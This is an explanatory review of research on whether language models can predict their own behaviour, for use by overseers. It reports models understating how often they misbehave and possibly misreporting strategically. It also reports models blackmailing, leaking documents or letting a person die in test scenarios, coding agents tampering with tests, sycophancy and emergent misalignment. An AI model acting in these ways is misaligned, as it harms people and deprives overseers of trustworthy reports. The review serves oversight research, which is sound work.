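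Binder and colleagues then changed M1's behaviour by training its GPT-4o version further on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about forecasts. If M1 had memorised a description of itself, that description would now be out of date. On prompts where M1's answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The forecasts had partly followed the change in behaviour, which would be useful to an overseer because developers often retrain their models.

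The failures are more relevant to agents. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when forecasting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama forecast its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, reached 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as whether a model can coordinate with a copy of itself.

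### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggested that M1 works by self-simulation, meaning that it internally computes the answer it would give and then extracts the property it was asked about. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network's layers. In the 1931 example, earlier layers could compute "Kingdom" and later layers could extract the "i", all within one pass. Self-simulation would explain why M1's forecasts followed its changed behaviour, because the same process would produce both. It remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings.

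Self-simulation should fail as outputs get longer. A model makes several hundred passes to write a 300-word review, and each pass takes account of the words already written. A forecaster that has to reply immediately gets only one pass before it starts its answer. If a story's opening sentence determines where it is set, and the setting determines the hero's name, the forecaster has to work out the opening and the setting before it can predict the name. An agent's tenth action may also depend on what a tool returns after the ninth, and even a perfect simulation of the model would not supply the contents of a file the agent hasn't opened.

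Research on a different kind of forecast gives self-simulation some indirect support. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other subjects, it instead tracked how strongly their answers concentrated on one option. A model that simulates its own answer would produce this pattern. The simulation can show how strongly the model favours an option but not whether that option is right, so the model would confidently predict success on a question that it always gets wrong in the same way.

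### Later evidence for a self-advantage

Binder and colleagues had to train their models before any advantage appeared. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for one without such training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks, two of which ask for forecasts. In one, a model predicts a specified word among the first ten of its reply, without writing the reply. In the other, it predicts which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. The remaining two tasks involve working backward from an output to its input. In one, a model sees one of its replies and picks which of five wordings of a question produced it. In the other, it writes ten clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess.

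Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, so a difference this large would be unlikely by chance). On the natural reading of the results table, the advantage comes from the forecasting tasks, where self-prediction scored 55% on the word task and 69% on the dilemmas, compared with averages of 52% and 62% for the ten models in the table. On the two reverse tasks, self-prediction scored slightly below the average.

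Results on the dilemmas seem to contradict the idea that models can't simulate themselves when their outputs are long. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 forecast the choice it would make after reasoning, and its forecasts predicted that choice more accurately than its quick answers did. But the forecast had only two options, and asking a model for a forecast may move it closer to its considered choice just by prompting it to consider more. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence for this in the open model Qwen3-32B. Asking it to forecast its choice made its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they think leads to a broader analysis. When they substituted this wider attention pattern into an ordinary run, it accounted for about 24% of the shift in the model's answer.

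*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used models' explanations to test for privileged access. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. An observer model then predicted the first model's verdict on a similar case, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors that observers made without them.

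Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-knowledge contributed by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same verdict. In all five families, a model's own explanation corrected more errors than the replacement did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The effect is small, equal to roughly one point of the observer's overall accuracy. Part of it may come from access to the model's written reasoning, although the one family without such reasoning also had an advantage.

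Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted the opposite.

### Evidence against a self-advantage

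A model may predict its own answers better than another model can, simply because the two models differ. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models of varying similarity. Some differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

The researchers measured which sentence in a pair, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked each model which was the better English sentence. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but the researchers found no additional benefit when the answers and probabilities came from the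 same model. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in real and nonsensical texts, gave the same result.

This is weaker evidence against a model's ability to forecast its own answers than it seems, because the questions were about English, not the model. A model can correctly say which sentence is grammatical even if it would be less likely to write that sentence.

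In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about their own behaviour. Their automated system finds an odd response, edits the prompt and samples new responses to see whether the oddity goes away. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The researchers then show a model its own conversation, ask it to predict whether a particular edit would change what it did, and compare the prediction with the experiment's result.

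For the M1/M2 test, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, were trained on 23,944 such questions about themselves and the same number about each other. They were then tested on about 1,500 new questions about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama. In both cases, the model trained to predict itself did no better than the other model trained to predict it. All the trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no special training and only read the conversation.

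Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes when Karvonen and colleagues asked whether a user's stated opinion had changed its answer. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The skill carried over from training questions that did not target this kind of case, but an outsider could learn the same skill from the same record.

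Training a model on self-forecasts could change its behaviour, so that the correct answers in the training data, which describe how it behaved before, are out of date. The researchers tried a version of the training that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its forecasts did not improve.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the forecast was about | Training to forecast | Outsider | Self-advantage |
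|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes | Different model trained on the record | Up to 17 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Giving in to "Are you sure?" | Yes | Different model trained on the record | None |
| Naphade and colleagues | A word in a reply, a choice in a dilemma | No | Other models with no record | Small |
| Mayne and colleagues | A verdict on a similar case, forecast by an observer | No | Explanation from another family | Small |
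| Song and colleagues | Not a forecast (judgements of sentences and words) | No | Models as similar as near twins | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of an edit to the prompt | Yes | Different model trained on the record | None |

The type of task probably matters most. Binder and colleagues found their large advantage and one of their null results with the same two models and the same method. A model's continuation of "Early in 1931, the" is close to arbitrary, so an outsider has no general rule for predicting it, while the model can produce it in a single internal pass. Whether a model gives in to a user who doubts its answer depends on broader patterns that an outsider can learn from examples, such as how hard the question is. Most of what an overseer wants to know about an agent is closer to this second kind of task.

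Training also matters, but not in a simple way. Li, Guo and colleagues found a self-advantage on questions about planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models and are unsure why their result differed. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a wider range of questions requires more training data. Both models might first have to learn Qwen's general habits before Qwen could benefit from access to itself. Size could be another reason, since these models are far smaller than those in which Binder and colleagues found the clearest effect.

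The meaning of a win or a tie depends on which model the target is compared with. The other models in Introspect-Bench had not studied the target's behaviour, so their loss doesn't show that the target's knowledge was private. They might have caught up with a few thousand examples. A near twin creates the opposite problem, because a tie can hide an ability that an overseer could still use. If the target forecasts by simulating itself, its twin can do the same and will usually be right about the target too. M2 in the original test avoids both problems fairly well, because it has the record of the target's behaviour but not the same internal workings.

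Language models have shown a large, lasting advantage over outside models in predicting their own answers only when the answers were short, and only after training. An outside model given the record, or sometimes just the conversation, has so far predicted behaviour that matters to oversight about as well as the model itself.

### Is it introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a genuine self-advantage would not establish introspection in the strong sense, for which they set two conditions. One is privileged access, which fails if someone could produce the report from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which requires the model to represent something about its own internal states, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than merely use them.

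They re-examined work by Ji-An and colleagues and showed how easily a test can fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, apparently by sensing its own activity. But a simple classifier that used only the words, before the model had processed them, predicted one set of these labels as well or better. For another set, when the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning was broken, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

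Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's result is evidence of privileged access, but they point out that self-simulation doesn't need second-order computation, because a model can run its usual process early and extract a letter from the result without representing that process. They compare this with sentiment analysis, which nobody calls introspection even though the model uses its internal states to classify a review as positive or not.

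This condition is stricter than necessary for an overseer who only wants to know what the model will do, because a simulated forecast is useful if it is accurate. Whether the forecast was simulated matters when the overseer wants to treat accurate forecasts as a reason to trust the model's other statements, such as its account of its motives. A model could simulate its next answer perfectly without being able to report why it would give that answer.

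Concept injection is a more direct test of whether models can monitor their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activity pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, they detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. *Latent Introspection* reports that an open Qwen model's written replies denied injections, although its internal activity contained signs of detection. When the researchers gave the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

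Singh and colleagues suspected that models notice only that something is odd. To test this, they added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, they could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

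Shiller repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026). He calls the evidence messy and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Only developers can examine the internals of the models most likely to introspect, so he argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different.

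Even if a model clearly succeeded at detecting an injected concept, an overseer would learn little about its forecasts. Detection requires noticing a disturbance that is already present, while forecasting requires working out what the model would do in response to a prompt. A coding agent could notice that someone had implanted the concept of the ocean and still be unable to predict whether it would edit a failing test. An agent that simulates its next answer well might also never notice the implant.

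### Letting the model ask a copy of itself

A model that can't reliably predict its own answer to a prompt can sometimes run the prompt and see the answer. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They then asked the models to answer the full versions as they would have without knowing the person's race and gender.

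The models were bad at predicting how they would have answered without certain details in the prompt. The researchers measured each answer by the log-odds of "yes", a scale on which a difference of 1.34 changes the odds by a factor of about four. Without special instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the details differed from its answers without them by 1.34 on average, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 differed by 3.85. When the researchers asked each model for the answer it would have given without the details, the differences grew to 5.46 and 9.24.

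Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its answer. A copy that never receives the person's race can't take it into account. But when the models were asked what they would have decided without such details, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy on only 35% of prompts and Qwen on only 8%. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 65% of its requests, and the models sometimes left out the question, as if the copy had read the earlier conversation. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, the models usually followed it but sometimes overrode it to side with the user.

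An overseer can avoid these mistakes by writing the prompt and running the copy itself. For a single answer, this makes the forecast unnecessary, and Binder and colleagues acknowledged that their own tasks therefore had no practical use. For an agent, the overseer would have to stage the whole job, which is hard enough to be a main reason for asking for a forecast. One rehearsal also shows only one of the things the model might do. A coding agent that edits the tests on one job in five will leave them alone in most rehearsals.

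## Can a model say how often it would misbehave?

To learn how often an agent edits the tests, an overseer can run many jobs and count, or ask the agent for an estimate. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two approaches on nine sets of behavioural tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without written reasoning, making twelve configurations. They forecast the results for each configuration in fifteen ways. In some, they asked the model about itself; in others, they asked it about AI agents in general or didn't ask it anything.

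Five of the nine sets use short exchanges. They measure how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, how much a person's demographic group affects the model's decisions on matters such as loans, and how well the model does on exam questions. They also measure how often it picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points, and how often it lies under pressure. In the other four sets, the model works as an agent. Two put it in charge of an airline's customer service, where customers demand things the airline's policy forbids. Another offers it forbidden tools under growing pressure, and the last gives it the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

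### Conditions, rates and noise

The test of giving in uses 57 school and university subjects as its conditions. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons when the user insists another option is right.

These measured rates are uncertain because each subject has only 20 questions. Suppose a model gets 16 of the 20 philosophy questions right at first and has a 25% chance of giving in on each. On average it will abandon four answers, but two or six would be unsurprising, so the measured rate could easily be 12% or 38%. Even a forecast of exactly 25% would therefore often differ from the measured rate.

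Blandfort and Pawar estimated the size of this problem by simulating repeat measurements and correlating pairs of simulated runs. The square root of that correlation is the noise ceiling, the score a perfect forecaster could expect. A correlation of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.8. They excluded cases where the runs correlated at less than 0.5, and cases where a model behaved identically in every condition, since those conditions could not be ranked.

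Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did badly on this test. When the researchers described the situation and asked how often it would change its answer, it forecast 0% for every subject. When they showed it the exact questions and the user's objections, its forecasts correlated with its measured rates at 0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave in correlated with Llama's measured rates at 0.37, and computing it required no forecast from Llama.

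### Whose behaviour the forecasts describe

The pattern was similar across all the tests. The table gives average correlations between forecast and measured rates.

| Who made the forecast, and about whom | What the forecaster saw | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
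| The model, about itself | Its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Nobody (average of the other models' measured rates) | Not applicable | 0.53 |

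More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the noise, and the uncertainty range allows a self-advantage of about 0.03 at most. The comparison with 0.35 is slightly unfair, because averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer test is to check whether one model's forecasts about itself match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. They correlated with the model's own rates at 0.27 and with other models' rates at 0.25.

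A model can only have private knowledge of its behaviour if its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. They divided the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average by the noise ceiling, squared the result and subtracted it from 1. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8 would give about 44%. Their estimates were about 4% for exam scores, 10% for picking wrong answers that earn more points, and 97% for breaking the airline's policy. The failure to find self-knowledge in the first two cases is therefore weak evidence that models lack it.

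On the two airline tests, where models had the most to know about themselves, they forecast their own behavior somewhat better than that of agents in general (correlations of 0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior as well or nearly as well (0.24 and 0.21), and each correlation rests on only seven conditions.

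The best predictor in the table, the average of other models' rates, has limited use for an overseer because someone must first test those models in the same situation. A company that can't stage a payment failure with live customer records for its own agent usually can't stage one for other agents either. It could use this predictor only if someone had already tested a similar model in that situation.

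The researchers also tried a simpler imitation of testing, in which another model wrote new scenarios from a description and they observed how the tested model behaved. The correlation was only 0.14 over all nine sets, but it was 0.56 on the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, higher than for any method of asking the model. When the scenario writer also saw the real prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. Its scenarios then copied the format of the originals, with an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave.

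### The flattering shift

Models forecast different rates for themselves than for agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given only a description, and 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, their forecasts for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, although they had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates.

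The models' bias resembles that of Epley and Dunning's students, but the models' self-forecasts lacked the advantage the students' had, which was better discrimination than their peers' forecasts.

The lower forecast is sometimes the more accurate one. On the test of picking wrong answers for points, the models' forecasts for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their forecasts for agents in general were 31 points too high. On the forbidden-tools test, both were too low, by 42 points for themselves and 35 for agents in general. Across all nine tests, asking about agents in general instead of "you" reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the typical error stayed about the same, at 27 points compared with 25 for "you". An overseer could use the generic question to remove much of the models' bias in their own favor, but would still not get a trustworthy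 rate.

Part of the shift seems to come from how models interpret the question. When asked "How often would you do this?", they tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", and so forecast exactly 0%, whereas they tend to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a check with six of the models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a typical assistant.

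The denials got worse when the question described the behaviour more precisely. When the question was vague, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would pick wrong answers for points 75% of the time on average. Its forecast fell to 0% once the question explained that the test counted deliberately wrong answers.

If models knew how often they would misbehave but were reluctant to admit it, their forecasts should improve when a question lets them avoid a direct admission. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method from survey research, in which the model says only how many items on a list it would do. They gave it the list with and without the sensitive item and used the difference between the counts as the forecast. These forecasts did not correlate with behaviour. Slang and a reassurance that "models do this all the time" produced useful answers about the forbidden tools from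 one model but not from the others. These results make simple reluctance an unlikely explanation, but Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

### Larger models, and training on the record

Larger models were not detectably better at forecasting their own behaviour. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between direct self-forecasts and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for six smaller models. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where the larger models did forecast better, they also did better on the generic-agent question, which suggests that they better understood AI assistants in general rather than themselves.

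Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach four open models about their own behaviour by training them on records of how often each had said yes to various kinds of question. From these records they calculated how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. This gap reflects a habit of agreeing, and it differs between models much more than the overall rate of agreement does. On categories of question left out of the training, the correlation between the gap Google's Gemma 4 31B predicted for itself and its actual gap rose from 0.76 before training to 0.95 after.

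But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were forecasting. It moved the gap by an average of 5 points in Gemma and 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's new forecasts partly described its behaviour before training. A developer would have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training to check whether the forecasts were still right, and those measurements would already provide the rates that the forecasts were meant to supply.

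The skill didn't carry over well to other behaviour either. Gemma's forecasts of demographic bias improved considerably, but when it was given only a description, its average correlation across four tests rose only from 0.03 to 0.07. Some of the apparent gains arose because training had made the models behave more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict.

The researchers also trained models to predict properties of single answers, as in the M1/M2 test. Llama's accuracy on these forecasts rose from 46% to 74%, while the correlation for its rate forecasts barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers hypothesize that training can teach a model to report what it already computes for its next answer, but that no single pass through the network contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. If so, training on rates can teach it little more than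 a list of facts about itself. They did not examine the models' internals to test this.

### What the agentic tests leave open

The evidence is weaker for agents than for chatbots. In the short exchanges, a model that is shown the exact test items gets all the information that defines the condition. In the airline tests, it is shown only the start of the job, so its forecast could be poor because a long interaction is hard to predict rather than because the model lacks self-knowledge.

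Missing information can't explain every failure. In the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, the models had the complete instructions and all the emails but still nearly always forecast a misbehavior rate of 0%. Measured rates in the lethal scenario were as high as 85%.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved in any of those scenarios, so there was no variation in their behaviour to forecast. They may be safe in those scenarios, or they may have behaved well because they recognised a published test. Blandfort and Pawar had no control to distinguish these explanations. They also ran the models only at low reasoning effort, so their results don't show what a model could forecast after thinking at length.

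### Broad traits and specific questions

Other researchers have given models personality questionnaires and compared the answers with behaviour, with mostly discouraging results. *The Personality Illusion* found that self-reported traits did not reliably predict what models did, and that assigning a model a persona changed its answers much more than its behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) tested questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and found that some scores ran opposite to the models' behaviour.

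One possible explanation is that psychologists designed these questionnaires for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items based on things language models do and gave them to 25 models, but the models' answers still failed to predict their behaviour.

Another explanation is that the questions are too broad. In people, traits such as agreeableness seldom correlate with a specific act at more than about 0.20, whereas stated intentions to perform that act correlate with it at about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared broad questions, such as whether the model sees itself as cautious, with specific ones, such as whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The study varied settings such as the instructions and the degree of randomness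 for 11 models, and checked whether each model's answers and behaviour rose and fell together.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people. Stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with sycophancy, and stated attitudes correlated at 0.67 with honesty, measured by how well a model calibrates its confidence. For the broad traits, no correlation on these tasks or the card game exceeded 0.07.

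Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation fell only to 0.53 for honesty, but to about zero (−0.07) for sycophancy. The models' answers to the questions were fairly stable, so the change was in their behaviour. One Qwen model was among the least sycophantic without the questionnaire, under the same settings that made it most sycophantic after the questionnaire. The questions had apparently worked as an instruction that the model followed.

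Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior once the conversations were separate. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine. The correlation was stable but negative in a test of implicit bias, where the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were.

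When an agent forecasts its actions and then acts in the same conversation, the forecasts and actions may correlate highly only because the agent can see what it said. An overseer who wants to know how the agent will behave on jobs where nobody questions it first should therefore ask for the forecast in a separate conversation.

### Preferences and the work that follows

Models also state preferences, some of which predict their behaviour in separate conversations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) asked five leading models to choose between pairs of entities from a set of 72, then observed what the models did when a task involved those entities.

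The models' donation advice closely matched their preferences, though nobody had told them to act on those preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, rankings based on the models' advice correlated with rankings based on their preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

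The link was much weaker for the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, and one did worse. On tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

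"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree. Reading a passage correctly is a different kind of behaviour, and a preference could affect the score only by changing how hard the model works.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that influence directly. They inferred the preferences of seven models from their choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. Each model then wrote pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations. For one piece in each pair, the model was told that a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked high if the work won a competition. For the other, the promised outcome was one it ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome picked the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the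 time, indistinguishable from chance.

The models could do better work when the instructions stressed the importance of performing well, and judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. Models did worse work for causes that most developers train models to avoid, and judges preferred it to work for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. As in the forecasts of misbehaviour, a tendency shared across models had a measurable effect, but the individual model's preferences did not.

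These results show that an overseer can't derive a forecast of how hard a model will work from its preferences. They don't show that models forecast their own effort wrongly, because neither study collected such forecasts. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *do llms have desires* cited other research in which models' reports of their motivation matched the tasks they chose. One of the researchers replied that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it will do.

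How well a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they chose between them in 3,000 dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal" or "it depends", the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because its remaining answers reflected stronger preferences. When the dilemmas also allowed those answers, many models used them so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below. An agent at work usually has to act, so the dilemmas that forced a choice are closer to its situation. An overseer should let the agent say "it depends" and give little weight to a preference it states only when forced.

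### Habits that training put in

The best evidence that models can describe their own behavior comes from models that researchers have deliberately changed. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, without describing the habit. The models could later describe what they had learned without any examples in the prompt, as Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) recount in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*.

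Vaugrante and colleagues studied a more alarming change called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful in many other ways. They produced this effect in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training some versions on wrong trivia answers and others on insecure code. They then retrained each version on correct answers or secure code.

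At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the model's replies were and asked it to rate itself in several ways. One way was to have it answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for "harmless" and the other for "harmful". The table shows averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07 across the measures.

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
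|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose with the harmful training and fell with the retraining. Over 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the second and third rows show that the retrained trivia models were slightly more harmful than the insecure-code models, yet rated themselves far less harmful. This is a serious weakness, because a developer who used the self-rating to judge whether retraining had worked would have been too optimistic about the trivia models, especially the two smaller sizes, which stayed much more harmful than the largest.

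It is also unclear how the models arrived at their ratings. A model trained to answer trivia wrongly might call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer for an AI assistant to give. This objection applies less to the insecure-code models, and their ratings changed less. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught models to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection, and they warn that a model capable of deception could misreport.

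### Do the results conflict?

Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether a model's description of itself changes when training makes it much more harmful, while Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model knows in which situations it misbehaves more. A model could correctly report that it had become harmful without knowing whether it gives in more often on law questions or chemistry questions.

The size and source of a difference probably also affect whether a model can report it. Hundreds or thousands of training examples that all encourage the same behavior can produce a large change that is easy to name, such as "takes risks" or "writes insecure code". Ordinary differences between two assistants come from many small features of their training and may have no simple description. That would explain why a model can describe a habit researchers trained into it but can't say how it differs from its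 competitors.

A less reassuring explanation is that harmful training changes both a model's behaviour and how it describes itself. Developers train ordinary assistants to be harmless, and the assistants describe themselves that way. Emergent misalignment may alter that description, removing the flattering bias from the model's forecasts as its misbehaviour increases. But a coding agent that learned reward hacking in training and still described itself as a careful assistant might keep forecasting that it would never tamper with the tests.

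Researchers could test these explanations by training the same habit into copies of a model at several strengths, with and without examples that preserve its usual self-image. They would then ask each copy, in a fresh conversation, how often it would show the habit and how often capable AI agents in general would. If only a copy's forecast about itself rose with the strength of the habit, its forecast would reflect something about the model itself, but if both rose, the training would have changed its view of AI agents in general.

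## Can an agent foresee how its task will turn out?

To forecast whether a repair will succeed, a coding agent has to judge both its own skill and how complicated the program is. An accurate forecast may only reflect which tasks are hard for everybody, as with the trivia forecasts that Kadavath and colleagues studied, but an overseer could still use it.

### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One read the problem and the code before any work began, another read the unfinished attempt at three points, and two reviewed the finished repair. One of those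 two was told to search for bugs before giving its estimate. None of the estimating agents could see the test results.

The table shows the average forecasts, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Forecast before the work | Forecast on review | Forecast after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
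| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was too high. Gemini's forecasts before the work were so close to 100% that they could hardly be used to rank the tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for working repairs were below 30%.

The AUROC figures are much less certain than the averages, because a model with only 22 successes has few to compare with its failures. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work (uncertainty range 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 on review (0.42 to 0.67). Still, in all three models the forecast made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer could see the finished repair. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair raises the reviewer's confidence. On a task in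 the web browser qutebrowser, the agent forecasting before the work gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the repair failed.

Confidence fell while the work was in progress. Claude's average went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. GPT's went from 67% to 47%. The averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within about five points of each other, and Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the attempts that succeeded. An overseer who cancelled every run on which confidence collapsed would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed.

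Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped more. One task in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was to make a missing identifier show up in search results. The repair added the identifier to the fields that the program fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched how the program treated similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data one step further and found that the function that assembles the reply left out the new field, so the program would fetch the identifier but not return it. This reviewer gave the repair a 25% chance, and it failed.

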